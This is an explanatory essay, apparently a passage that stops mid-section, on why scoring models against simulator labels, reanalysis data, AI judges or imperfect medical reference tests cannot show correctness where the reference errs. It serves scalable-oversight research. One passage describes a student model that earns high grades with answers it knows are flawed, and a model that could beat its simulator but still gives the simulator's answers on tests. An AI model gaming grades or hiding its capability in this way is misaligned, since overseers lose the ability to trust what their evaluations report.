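# Why agreement with a simulator cannot show correctness where the simulator errs

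## What is being claimed about agreement with a simulator?

A simulator is a computer program that calculates an answer from a theory and a set of approximations. Chemists use simulators to calculate the energy of a molecule, engineers to calculate how air flows around a wing, and meteorologists to predict tomorrow's pressure map. Over the last two decades, researchers have also used simulators to train and test machine-learning models. They run the simulator on thousands or millions of cases and store each answer as a *simulator label*, which they treat as the correct answer for that case. They then train a model to predict the labels and test it on labels they left out of the training.

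Scoring a model by its agreement with a simulator works well as long as the simulator is right. Where the simulator is wrong, a model gets full marks for copying the mistake and loses marks for giving the correct answer. Few people who work with simulators would deny this, but it is less obvious how much follows from it, especially for people who hope to use simulators to test AI systems on problems too hard for any human to mark.

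### Why developers use simulator labels

The obvious alternative is to check answers against measurements, but these are often scarce. Rautela, Scheinker and colleagues (2026) report in *Sim+Real* that simulations of moving fluids are plentiful and finely detailed, while experiments are costly, noisy and often incomplete. In the four fluid systems they studied, the simulator gives both velocity and pressure, but the laboratory measurements give only velocity. The shortage is worse at the atomic scale. Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026) point out in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* that experimenters have plenty of data on bulk properties of matter but little on microscopic ones, such as the force on a single atom. Sometimes the real setting is inaccessible. According to *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), developers train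 models for spacecraft navigation almost entirely on simulator output, then use them on a physical system that the simulator only approximates.

One of the two main sources of labels in the fields where this matters most is density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energies of molecules and materials from quantum mechanics. DFT works with the overall density of the electrons, which takes far less computation than tracking all the electrons together. But one term in the calculation has no usable exact form, so chemists have to choose an approximation for it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) counts more than 200 of these approximations, so "DFT" is a family of simulators whose answers differ somewhat.

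The other source is reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physics model's short-range forecasts. The *Fact sheet* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) explains that observations are patchy and contain errors, and that the forecasts fill the gaps. ECMWF's current reanalysis, ERA5, goes back to 1940, and ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) reports that developers have trained most of today's AI weather models on it. A reanalysis differs from a pure simulation because observations keep correcting it towards the actual weather, but where observations are sparse, it relies mostly on the physics model.

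Another reason to want simulator labels comes from people who think about AI systems more capable than their makers. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) said that the ideal test task should come from the real world, be too hard for humans to evaluate directly, and have a known correct answer. Leike called getting all of these at once "the whole problem". Some games, such as Go, avoid this difficulty because their rules settle who has won, so a program can learn moves that top players might not even recognise as good. Health advice comes with no such signal, as Ajeya Cotra observed in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Testers also cannot always hire a better expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* starts from the observation that the best human specialists each know one narrow area.

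Researchers who develop methods for this situation mostly have to test them on problems whose answers are already known. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting true answers out of language models without human labels. To check the methods, they used problems with known answers, such as school mathematics, and they acknowledge that this check would not be possible for real tasks beyond human ability.

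A simulator can calculate a real physical quantity for any case it can represent, without anyone knowing the answer beforehand. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) used such answers to train language models in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*. They generated random mechanical scenes with pulleys, blocks and slopes, ran them in the physics engine MuJoCo, and asked the models for quantities such as a block's velocity after three seconds. A model received a reward only if its answer fell within 5% of the simulator's value, and no human marked the answers. The only condition on Leike's list still in doubt is whether the simulator's answer is correct.

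### Truth, reference and kinds of error

Suppose a bathroom scale reads two kilos high. A woman who weighs 70 kilos steps on it and sees 72. Two friends have guessed her weight, one at 72 and the other at 70. If she checks the guesses against the scale, the guess of 72 seems exactly right and the guess of 70 seems two kilos too low.

Her actual weight is the *truth*, the value in the world that the scale's reading and the friends' answers are meant to match. The scale's reading is the *reference*, which is whatever someone scores the answers against, whether or not it is true. The *agreement score* is how closely a set of answers matches the reference, and *accuracy* is how closely the answers match the truth. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the international vocabulary of measurement, also ties accuracy to a true value.

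Machine-learning papers use these terms more loosely. They often call a match with the test labels "accuracy" and the labels "ground truth", wherever the labels came from. The climate-model comparison *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) trains its entrants on ERA5 and scores them against ERA5 as "reference ground truth", though it acknowledges that observations only poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its climate trends. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also uses ERA5 as the truth, states that ERA5 only approximates the real atmosphere, and leaves ERA5's errors out of the scoring. A reader who sees only the table of scores may not realize that they measure agreement with ERA5 rather than with the real atmosphere.

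References can also disagree with each other. *The carbon cost of materials discovery* (2025) reports on a model that predicts the maximum possible efficiency of solar-cell materials. The model's predictions differed from its DFT reference by 6.8 percentage points on average, and a second DFT method differed from that reference by 7.2 points on the same materials. Both DFT methods are respectable, but because they differ this much, at least one must be wrong by 3.6 points or more on average, and the comparison does not show which.

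The scale's reading also varies by half a kilo depending on where the woman puts her feet. If she weighs herself twenty times and takes the average, this variation mostly disappears, because the reading goes up about as often as down. This is *random error*, which averages to zero over similar cases. No amount of averaging removes the extra two kilos. They are *systematic error*, or bias, which recurs in the same direction in similar cases.

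The distinction matters for machine learning because a model can learn whatever recurs. A model trained on ten thousand readings from this scale will find no pattern in the wobble, but it will learn the two-kilo error very well, and more readings from the same scale will only reinforce that error. A real simulator's bias is seldom constant. Behler and colleagues write that the accuracy of DFT varies dramatically across the periodic table and between types of chemical bond, so a fairer comparison might be a scale that reads high for tall people and low for short ones. A model with enough examples can still learn that pattern.

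### The argument

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A test compares a model's answers with a reference, and the reference consists of simulator labels.
2. The agreement score depends only on how far the model's answers lie from those labels.
3. In some cases the label differs from the truth by more than the margin that matters.
4. For those cases the testers have no evidence except the labels.

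Where the simulator errs, a high agreement score cannot show that the model is correct, and a low score cannot show that it is wrong.

The first two premises just describe how people build such tests. The premise that some labels are materially wrong is a factual claim about a particular simulator, and it can be false. The only premise the testers can change is that they have no evidence besides the simulator. They could, for instance, take measurements.

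The claim includes the phrase "the margin that matters" because every simulator is slightly wrong. With the 5% tolerance that Prabhudesai and colleagues allowed, a language model that gives the true value still earns its reward if the physics engine's value is 1% off, but earns nothing if the engine's value is 10% off.

A model that exactly matches a materially wrong label is certain to be wrong too. The conclusion is worded more weakly than this because testers usually do not know which labels are wrong. Disagreement with the simulator is no sign that a model is more accurate, since most answers that differ from a wrong one are also wrong. For example, a friend who guesses 60 kilos disagrees with the scale but is further from the truth than the scale is.

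Behler and colleagues come closest to making this argument in print. Their roadmap grew out of a workshop of specialists who build models of atoms and molecules, mostly from DFT labels. They warn that an internally consistent dataset "will validate well against itself even if it is systematically wrong", and that a model trained on it inherits the errors without any visible sign. They add that a model's uncertainty of 5 millielectronvolts of energy per atom may mean little if DFT itself is uncertain by 50 for the property in question.

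Good testing practice can make a simulator's errors harder to see. *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator* (2026) recommends computing test labels with the same DFT settings that produced the training labels. For models trained on one large dataset, OMat24, this change alone cut the apparent energy error by more than half, with no change to the models. The recommendation makes sense for measuring how well a model has learned the DFT calculations it was trained on. But the resulting score cannot reveal a poor choice of settings, because the training and test labels were computed with the same ones.

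Rautela and colleagues show how far scores against a simulator and scores against real measurements can diverge. They trained models on simulated flows, continued the training on laboratory measurements alone, and tested the results on both. Error against the simulations rose in all eight of their settings, with a median increase of about 335%. Someone who could test only against the simulator would have concluded that training on real measurements had made the models much worse. This evidence is at most suggestive, because the simulated and real test cases differed. The researchers attribute the rise to forgetting, which happens because the later training has no simulated examples to keep the models accurate on them, so the 335% does not measure how wrong the simulators were.

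### What the argument does not claim

The claim is compatible with simulators being useful, even inaccurate ones. Nan Jiang, who works on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), distinguishes two uses for them in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*. The first is as a near-exact replica of the real system, in which engineers train a controller before deploying it. The second is as a cheap sandbox, in which they debug the whole procedure before repeating it with real data. A rough simulator is good enough for the sandbox because the engineers throw away whatever they trained there.

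Agreement is also good evidence where people have already checked the simulator. In school mechanics, for example, centuries of experiment support the equations. It is therefore not very surprising that the language models of Prabhudesai and colleagues also improved on real mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, one of them from 19.8% to 25.2%. The Olympiad's answers did not come from MuJoCo, so this gain is stronger evidence of correctness than a high score on the simulated questions would have been.

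Some simulators have been checked more than others, though, and some of the checks are themselves calculations. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* describes a benchmark that tested 217 versions of DFT against 1,505 reference values. Most of those values came from a more exact quantum-mechanical theory, not from laboratory measurements.

Sometimes the goal is to imitate the simulator. In *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) released more than 140 million DFT calculations, which had taken billions of processor-hours, so that others could train models to give similar answers with a fraction of the computation. A chemist who would have run DFT anyway loses little by using a fast copy, and the agreement score measures the right thing for that chemist because the simulator's answer is the target. Some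 of the people interviewed for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) regarded AI weather models as, at best, efficient simulations of the physics models behind the reanalysis. They meant this as a limitation, but many users would be satisfied with an efficient simulation of a good forecast.

A simulator can even be wrong about every value and still be right about what people want to know. If the woman with the faulty scale loses three kilos, the scale will show a loss of three kilos, because the bias cancels. Chemists constantly rely on this because they mostly care about the difference in energy between the start and the end of a reaction. Behler and colleagues note that DFT's errors cancel better in such derived quantities than those of machine-learning models, because they are more systematic. Whether a simulator errs by more than the margin that matters therefore depends on the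 quantity someone intends to use.

### Being better and being able to tell

"Nobody could tell whether this model beats its simulator" and "this model does not beat its simulator" are different claims, though they are easy to confuse. Whether a model is more accurate than its simulator depends on the model and the world, even if nobody checks. The friend who guessed 70 kilos was right before anybody fetched a second scale. People's ability to tell depends on their evidence, which can change while the model stays the same.

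The numbered argument concerns only what people could tell. A model trained on flawed labels might still end up more accurate than their source, a possibility that researchers study under the name *Weak-to-strong generalization* (OpenAI, 2023), but the argument gives no reason to believe that this has happened in any given case. The model's own confidence is a poor guide. In the spacecraft study, when the developers guessed wrongly about how the simulated images differed from real ones, the model became less accurate and its confidence did not reflect this.

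If developers train a model to agree with a simulator and cannot tell its correct departures from its mistaken ones, they will penalise both. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the general problem to that of a student whose teacher is less intelligent than the student. The student may learn to write answers that earn high grades, even while knowing that they are flawed. Similarly, a model could be able to outperform its simulator and still give the simulator's answer on every test the developers run.

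## Why does a copy of the simulator outscore a more accurate model?

When guesses are checked against a bathroom scale that reads two kilos high, a wrong guess can score better than the correct one without matching the scale exactly. If a third friend guesses that the woman weighs 73.9 kilos, he is nearly four kilos too high. He still scores better than the friend who correctly guessed 70, because his guess is only 1.9 kilos from the scale's reading of 72, while the correct answer is two kilos from it.

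The third friend scores better because the guess and the scale err in the same direction. How much an agreement score misleads depends on how much the model's errors overlap with the simulator's, and can be calculated with some short algebra.

### Numerical answers

In each case, the model answers f, the simulator answers s, and the true answer is t. Testers often score numerical answers by mean squared error, which is the average of (f − s)² over all cases. A lower score is better.

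The gap between the model and the simulator is also the difference between their errors, since f − s = (f − t) − (s − t). Squaring both sides and averaging over the cases gives:

mean of (f − s)² = mean of (f − t)² + mean of (s − t)² − 2 × mean of (f − t)(s − t)

The left side is the score, which the testers can calculate. The right side is the model's true error plus the simulator's true error, minus twice the mean product of the two errors. This product is positive when the model and the simulator err in the same direction, so shared errors lower the score.

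An exact copy has the same error as the simulator in every case, so the two errors cancel and it scores 0, however bad the simulator is. A perfect model has no error, so its score comes entirely from the simulator's error. With the faulty scale, which is off by two kilos, a perfect model scores 4, the square of that error. No model can score below 4 unless its average error is in the same direction as the scale's.

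Suppose a model's only error is a fraction of the simulator's error. If the fraction is one half, the model predicts 71 kilos, and its true squared error and its score are both 1. As the fraction increases from zero to one, the true squared error rises from 0 to 4 while the score falls from 4 to 0. A developer who saves several versions of such a model and keeps the one with the best score will keep the most biased one.

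If the mean product of the errors is zero, the discount disappears. Every model's score is then its own true error plus the same constant, and the ranking of models survives. All of them look worse than they are, but they look worse by the same amount. This is roughly what happens when the simulator's error is purely random, like the wobble in the scale's readings, because the products average out over enough fresh test cases. (On the cases it trained on, a model can memorise the wobble, which is one reason to test on others.)

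People usually describe this condition as uncorrelated errors, which is slightly too loose. If the scale always reads two kilos high and a friend always guesses one kilo high, neither error varies, so they are not correlated. Yet the friend's squared difference from the scale is 1, while a perfect guesser's is 4, so the friend ranks higher. For the ranking to be safe, the mean product of the simulator's and the model's errors has to be zero, and a constant bias in the simulator can make it nonzero.

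Subtracting one model's score from another's shows when a flawed simulator does no harm. The simulator's own error drops out, and for two models f and g what remains is:

difference in scores = difference in true errors − 2 × mean of (f − g)(s − t)

The simulator's errors distort the comparison only to the extent that they line up with the differences between the two models. A simulator could be badly wrong about heavy metals and still rank two models correctly if both give the same answers for heavy metals. Testers can calculate the difference between the models, f − g, for every case, but they cannot calculate the simulator's error, s − t, without knowing the truth.

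### Yes-or-no answers

Many scientific questions, such as whether a material is stable, have only two possible answers. Suppose a simulator answers 900 of 1,000 such questions correctly. Because each question has only one wrong answer, a model agrees with the simulator when both are right or both are wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Errors shared with the simulator | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
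| Exact copy | 100 | 100 | 90% | 100% |
| Copies 80% of the simulator's errors, otherwise right | 80 | 80 | 92% | 98% |
| Copies 20% of the simulator's errors, otherwise right | 20 | 20 | 98% | 92% |
| Perfect model | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Errors independent of the simulator's | 50 | 5 | 95% | 86% |

In the first four rows, the order by agreement is the reverse of the order by accuracy. These models are right wherever the simulator is right, so a model can improve only by correcting one of the simulator's errors, and each correction lowers its agreement by a point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this holds in general for yes-or-no questions. If every model is right wherever the reference is right, scoring against the reference reverses the models' true order.

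The model in the last row makes mistakes at the same 5% rate whether or not the simulator is wrong. It misses 45 of the 900 questions that the simulator gets right and 5 of the 100 that it gets wrong. The model agrees with the simulator on 855 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, or 86% of the questions. This is the lowest score in the table, although the model is more accurate than the top two scorers.

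If every model's errors were independent of the simulator's, agreement would still rank models by accuracy, as it does for numerical answers. Each extra point of accuracy would add 0.8 points of agreement, up to 90% for a perfect model. The ranking can be wrong when some models share more of the simulator's errors than others. A model with independent errors and the same 90% accuracy as the simulator would agree with it only 82% of the time, 18 points less than an equally accurate copy.

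As in the table, agreement gives a model undeserved credit for every simulator error it repeats and denies it deserved credit for every one it avoids. Agreement therefore overstates accuracy when the model repeats more than half of the simulator's errors, understates it when the model repeats fewer than half, and equals it at exactly half.

An exact reversal requires models that are right wherever the simulator is right, and real models rarely meet that condition perfectly. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work which found that when one classifier is more accurate than another on real data, it is also right on most of the cases the other gets right. To illustrate the reversal, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and took as the reference the answers of the language model GPT-4, which got 84% of the questions right. They then created a series of hypothetical better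 models by taking the answers of another model, Claude Sonnet, and correcting more and more of its mistakes.

These invented models show that the mechanism works, but not how often it occurs. In a second test, Dorner and colleagues used the ten best real models on a public leaderboard in July 2024, with Llama-3 70B's answers as the reference. Llama-3 was right 79% of the time. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed, which is about what we would expect because real models also make some mistakes that the reference does not.

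### An AI judge in the simulator's place

The largest body of evidence on how much error separate systems share in practice comes from language models, because developers often use one model to grade the answers of others. The grading model, or judge, serves as the simulator. Researchers can measure how much shared errors distort its grades by choosing questions with a trustworthy answer key and hiding the key from the judge.

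Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers to MMLU questions from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

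On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. They did so 60% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. One pair on HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

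Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because a plausible wrong answer can mislead otherwise unrelated models. Shared errors raise the agreement score whatever their cause.

Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge. They used the judge's answers as the answer key, scored the other models against it, and compared these scores with the models' real accuracy. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially models from the same family, and to underrate models more accurate than itself. As a result, the gap between weak and strong models looked smaller than it was.

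The overrating is the more informative part of this result because it shows that the weak models share many of the judge's mistakes. If the errors were independent and wrong answers fell at random, the judge would underrate every model that does better than guessing, because it would mark more correct answers wrong than wrong answers right.

Agreement can also overrate a model that is better than the simulator, as it does for the model in the table above with 92% accuracy and an agreement score of 98%. The stronger models that Kim and colleagues tested were underrated because they avoided enough of the judge's errors, but nobody had trained them specifically to reproduce the judge's answers. A scientific model trained on a simulator's labels will probably share more of the simulator's errors than these models shared of the judge's. It could therefore be slightly more accurate than the simulator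 and still get a score well above its true accuracy.

### How much an agreement score leaves open

If testers know how accurate the simulator is but not which of its answers are wrong, they can use an agreement score to work out a range for the model's accuracy, but not its exact value.

Suppose a simulator is 90% accurate on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a model gives the same answer as the simulator on 900 of them. The simulator is wrong on 100 questions, and the model disagrees with it on 100. In the best case, these are the same 100 questions, and the model is perfect. In the worst case, the two sets do not overlap, so the model is wrong everywhere it disagrees with the simulator and also repeats all 100 of the simulator's errors, which makes it 80% accurate.

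In the general case, let A be the model's agreement with the simulator, b the simulator's accuracy, and x the unknown share of questions on which the two agree on a wrong answer.

1. When the two agree, the model is right in A − x of all cases.
2. When they disagree, the model is right wherever the simulator is wrong, which adds (1 − b) − x.
3. The model's accuracy is therefore A + 1 − b − 2x.
4. The share x cannot be larger than A or 1 − b. It also cannot be smaller than 0 or A − b, because the simulator is right in only b of the cases and any agreement beyond that must be on wrong answers.

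Substituting the largest and smallest possible values of x shows that the model's true accuracy lies between |A + b − 1| and 1 − |A − b|. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives limits of this kind for medical tests, and one of its worked examples has the same range of 80% to 100%.

With a simulator that is 90% accurate, the limits for other scores are:

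| Agreement with the simulator | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 98% | 88% | 92% |
| 92% | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 86% | 76% | 96% |
| 75% | 65% | 85% |

Above 90% agreement, a model's highest possible accuracy falls as its score rises. A model that scores 98% must get at least 8% of the questions wrong. As long as the simulator is right more than half the time, no agreement score can show that a model is more accurate than the simulator, because the lowest accuracy consistent with the score is never above the simulator's own. But a model that agrees with this simulator less than 80% of the time must be less accurate than it. The simulator is wrong on only 10% of the questions, so a model that disagrees on more than 20% must be wrong on more than 10%.

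A simulator's errors can distort comparisons between models more than individual scores. An agreement score can differ from the true accuracy by as much as the simulator's error rate, in either direction. If the simulator is wrong 10% of the time, two models would have to differ by more than 20 points of accuracy before their scores were guaranteed to rank them correctly. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models often differ by only a few points, so a reference would have to mark more than 99% of each model's answers correctly to guarantee the order. These are worst-case figures, and knowing which errors the models share can narrow them.

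Numerical answers have similar limits. If a model's root-mean-square error is 5 millielectronvolts per atom against its simulator, and the simulator's is 50 against the truth, the model's error against the truth lies between 45 and 55. The figures of 5 and 50 come from the roadmap by Behler and colleagues. A developer who reported the 5 as the model's error would understate it by a factor of at least nine.

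All of these limits depend on b, and b has to come from outside the comparison. An agreement of 90% could mean a perfect model and a simulator that is 90% accurate. It could equally mean a perfect simulator and a model that is 90% accurate, and the table of answers might be the same down to the last entry. Statisticians say that the model's accuracy is not identifiable from such data, meaning that different truths would have produced the same data. (Some methods estimate accuracy from several sources of answers at once, but they need further assumptions.)

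The same difficulty arises when an AI judge compares two pieces of writing and tends to prefer the longer one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a natural correction that estimates the quality of each text and the judge's preference for length together. In that model, the judge's verdicts give no information about how much of a text's success comes from quality and how much from length, so the analyst's starting assumptions determine the split. Across fifteen real judges, the bias ranged from strong in cheap ones to absent in the most capable, so an estimate for one judge does not carry over to another.

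A simulator is more accurate on some kinds of cases than on others, so a figure for b also has to come from cases like those in the test.

### The same bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem imperfect reference standard bias, or gold standard bias. They usually evaluate a new test for a disease by comparing it with an established test, which also makes mistakes. They want to know the new test's *sensitivity*, the share of sick people it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. The comparison gives them only apparent sensitivity and specificity, measured against the older test's results. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) extends some of this medical work to AI judges.

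In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers to report "percent agreement", rather than sensitivity and specificity, when they compare a diagnostic test with anything less than an accepted reference standard. Agreement will be poor if the new test is better than the old one, but it may also be poor if the new test is bad, and the FDA says there is "no statistical solution" for telling these situations apart. It also advises against the common practice of rechecking only the cases where the tests disagree, since tests that agree can both be wrong.

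Even this rule is less strict than it seems, because the FDA defines a reference standard as the best available method, which need not be perfect. A figure that a company may properly call sensitivity can therefore still be a measure of agreement. Obradović criticises the guidance on this point.

When the reference's mistakes are random, the new test usually looks worse than it is. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated a test with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 85%. When they made a random 5% of the reference diagnoses wrong, the apparent figures fell to about 93% and 79%. The best tests are underestimated the most. In their simulations, a regulator that required 99% agreement with a reference with 5% errors would reject a perfect test more than 99.999% of the time.

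McHugh and colleagues found a similar decline in a real trial of a blood test for sepsis, in which a panel of three experts supplied the reference diagnoses. They measured how reliably the test ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.887 for the 290 patients on whom the panel and the hospital doctors all agreed, and 0.818 for all 447 patients. Errors in the reference diagnoses could account for the whole decline, because the result fell to 0.815 when they added random errors to the 290 agreed diagnoses at the rate they had estimated for the full group. However, patients who divide a panel of experts may also be harder to diagnose, which would lower the test's real performance.

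If researchers already know how accurate the reference is, they can try to correct for its errors. Habibzadeh (2022), in *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test*, works through an invented study of 600 people in which the reference is an older test with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. Measured against the older test, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 71%, which the correction raises to 95%.

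The correction works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Without that assumption, the new test's sensitivity could be as low as 49% or as high as 100% given the same results. The older test's known accuracy implies that 120 of the 600 people are sick and that 48 of its 150 positive results are false alarms. The new test is also positive for 107 of those 150 people. If the 107 include all 48 false alarms, only 59 of them are sick. If the new test also missed every sick person the older test missed, it detected only those 59 of the 120 sick people, which is 49%.

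Tests often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same kind of sample. Rapid COVID-19 tests and the laboratory PCR tests used to evaluate them both start from a swab, and if the swab picked up no virus, both will probably miss the infection. In the final results of its manufacturer's study, BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid test, missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR had found. Obradović recalculated this figure by assuming, based on earlier studies, that PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false alarms.

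Out of every 100 infected people, PCR would then find 90, and BinaxNOW would find about 76 of those. BinaxNOW could have found at most about four of the ten that PCR missed, because few people in the study tested positive on the rapid test and negative on PCR. Its true miss rate was therefore between 20% and 23.9%. The company's interim results had put the rate at 8.3%.

Here the shared errors made the new test look better than it was, but they can also make a test look worse. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* that the direction depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that both tests have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and that the new test repeats half of the older test's errors. If 100 out of 1,000 people are sick, the older test flags 80 sick people and 180 healthy ones. The new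 test flags 70 of those sick people and 90 of those healthy ones, so its apparent sensitivity is 160 out of 260, or 62%, which is below the true 80%. If 900 out of 1,000 are sick, the same calculation gives 86%, which is above it.

A search for new materials can resemble the first of these situations. If few candidates are really stable, many of those the simulator marks as stable will be false positives, and a model that correctly rejects them will seem to miss good materials.

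The assumed accuracy of the reference can also change a test's estimated accuracy, even when the data stay the same. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, studied brain recordings of emergency patients. Specialists read each recording once with the patient's medical information and again without it, and the researchers used the first reading as the reference for the second. Assuming the first reading was perfect, they estimated the second's specificity at 64%. Assuming the first caught 90% of abnormal recordings and cleared 98% of normal ones, they estimated it at 81%. Both estimates also assume that the two readings err independently, which is doubtful because they are readings of the same recording.

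Obradović acknowledges that finding the right assumption looks like an endless task, because measuring the accuracy of one reference seems to require a better reference, and then another to check that one. Doctors can often avoid this problem because they have other sources of evidence about a disease. An autopsy or a biopsy may reveal what the patient had, whatever the original tests showed.

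## Can a model trained on simulator labels become more accurate than the simulator?

A model trained on a simulator's labels can become more accurate than the simulator, and researchers have seen this in many experiments where they knew the true answers. If it never happened, the argument about agreement would matter little in practice, because no such model could score lower for being more accurate than the simulator. Whether it happens in a particular case depends on what kind of errors the simulator makes and whether the model can learn them.

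### What averages out and what stays

A model can most easily become more accurate than its labels by averaging out their random error. A model trained on many readings from the faulty bathroom scale learns the two-kilo bias but not the half-kilo wobble, so it is slightly more accurate than the scale. A single reading has a mean squared error of 4.25, 4 from the bias and 0.25 from the wobble, while the model has a mean squared error of 4.

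The gain is small because most of the scale's error is bias. If the scale had no bias and its readings varied randomly by two kilos, the same training would remove nearly all the error.

Many simulators have almost no random error. A DFT program run twice on the same molecule with the same settings gives practically the same answer, so its errors are fixed. Whether a model trained on those answers reproduces the errors depends on whether they follow a pattern it can learn. If the error grows with the number of metal atoms, a model will easily learn it and repeat it on new molecules. If the error varies from one molecule to the next in a way the model cannot represent, it averages out as random noise would. The same error can therefore act as random noise for one model and as systematic error for a more flexible one.

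*Learning From Simulators* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) analyzes flexible models trained only on simulations. The simulators generate whole cases, such as an epidemic together with the case counts that a health agency would have recorded. A neural network then learns to predict something about the epidemic, such as its transmission rate, from the counts. With enough simulated cases and training by squared error, the network's prediction converges to the simulator's conditional mean, which is the average of the true values across all simulated cases with the same counts. If half of the simulated epidemics with certain case counts have a transmission rate of 0.2 and the other half 0.4, the network will predict 0.3, even if real epidemics with those counts nearly always have a rate of 0.4.

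They also give a limit on how badly such a network can do in reality:

excess error on real cases ≤ excess error on simulated cases + 2 × L × D

Excess error is how much worse the network does than the best possible predictor, and L is the largest possible penalty for one case. D measures the mismatch between simulator and world. It is the largest difference between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the world. If L is 1 and D is 0.05, the last term is 0.1. More simulations can shrink the first term on the right towards zero, but they don't change the last term. Dudley and Eisenberg conclude that if the simulator lacks an essential mechanism, the only remedy is to correct the simulator.

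This is an upper limit, so a network can do much better than it guarantees. Dudley and Eisenberg report that such networks had nearly three times the forecasting skill of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's median model early in the COVID-19 pandemic, without training on any real data. That comparison is with other forecasts, so it does not show whether the networks were more accurate than their own simulators.

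The convergence result assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent whatever the simulator does. A model is more likely to avoid the simulator's systematic errors if it lacks that flexibility, or if it has already learned something useful from another source.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Most of the evidence on prior learning comes from language models. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might one day train AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weak AI model in place of the people. They trained a small language model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers in this field usually call the source of the labels the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A simulator that provides labels is therefore a teacher.

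The researchers also trained the large model on true labels and used its accuracy as a ceiling. They measured how much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling the student recovered. In one image-recognition test, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, while the ceiling was 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or about 42%.

The main experiments covered 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. A GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was not much weaker than they were, but almost nothing when it was very weak. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

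The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have shared some wrong answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy. Adding a training term that rewards a student for confident answers, even when they contradict the label, reduced the copying further. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

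When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during a single pass through the data, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy was highest recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when agreement with the teacher was highest. A developer who had only the teacher's labels would have to choose the stopping point by agreement and would lose those 10 points. OpenAI's researchers could measure this difference only because they had kept the true labels.

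They then varied the kind of mistakes while keeping the number the same. In one experiment on science questions, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers almost perfectly and was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they instead flipped as many true labels at random as the teacher had gotten wrong, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

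In a more extreme test, every question included an added sentence that stated the teacher's answer, which made copying trivial. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence term it fell from about 80% to less than 5%. The teacher's accuracy did not change in any of these comparisons, so it cannot by itself predict how good the student will be.

The encouraging results may not carry over to scientific models. OpenAI's student models had already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, which probably contained much of what they needed for these tasks. The weak labels mostly had to indicate which task to do. A chemistry model trained from scratch only on DFT labels has no comparable source of information about real molecules. Any advantage it has over DFT must come from how its design restricts what it can learn.

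### Inherited and filtered error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that such restrictions can guarantee an improvement. Let the student answer f, the teacher s, and the true answer be t. Their theorem is:

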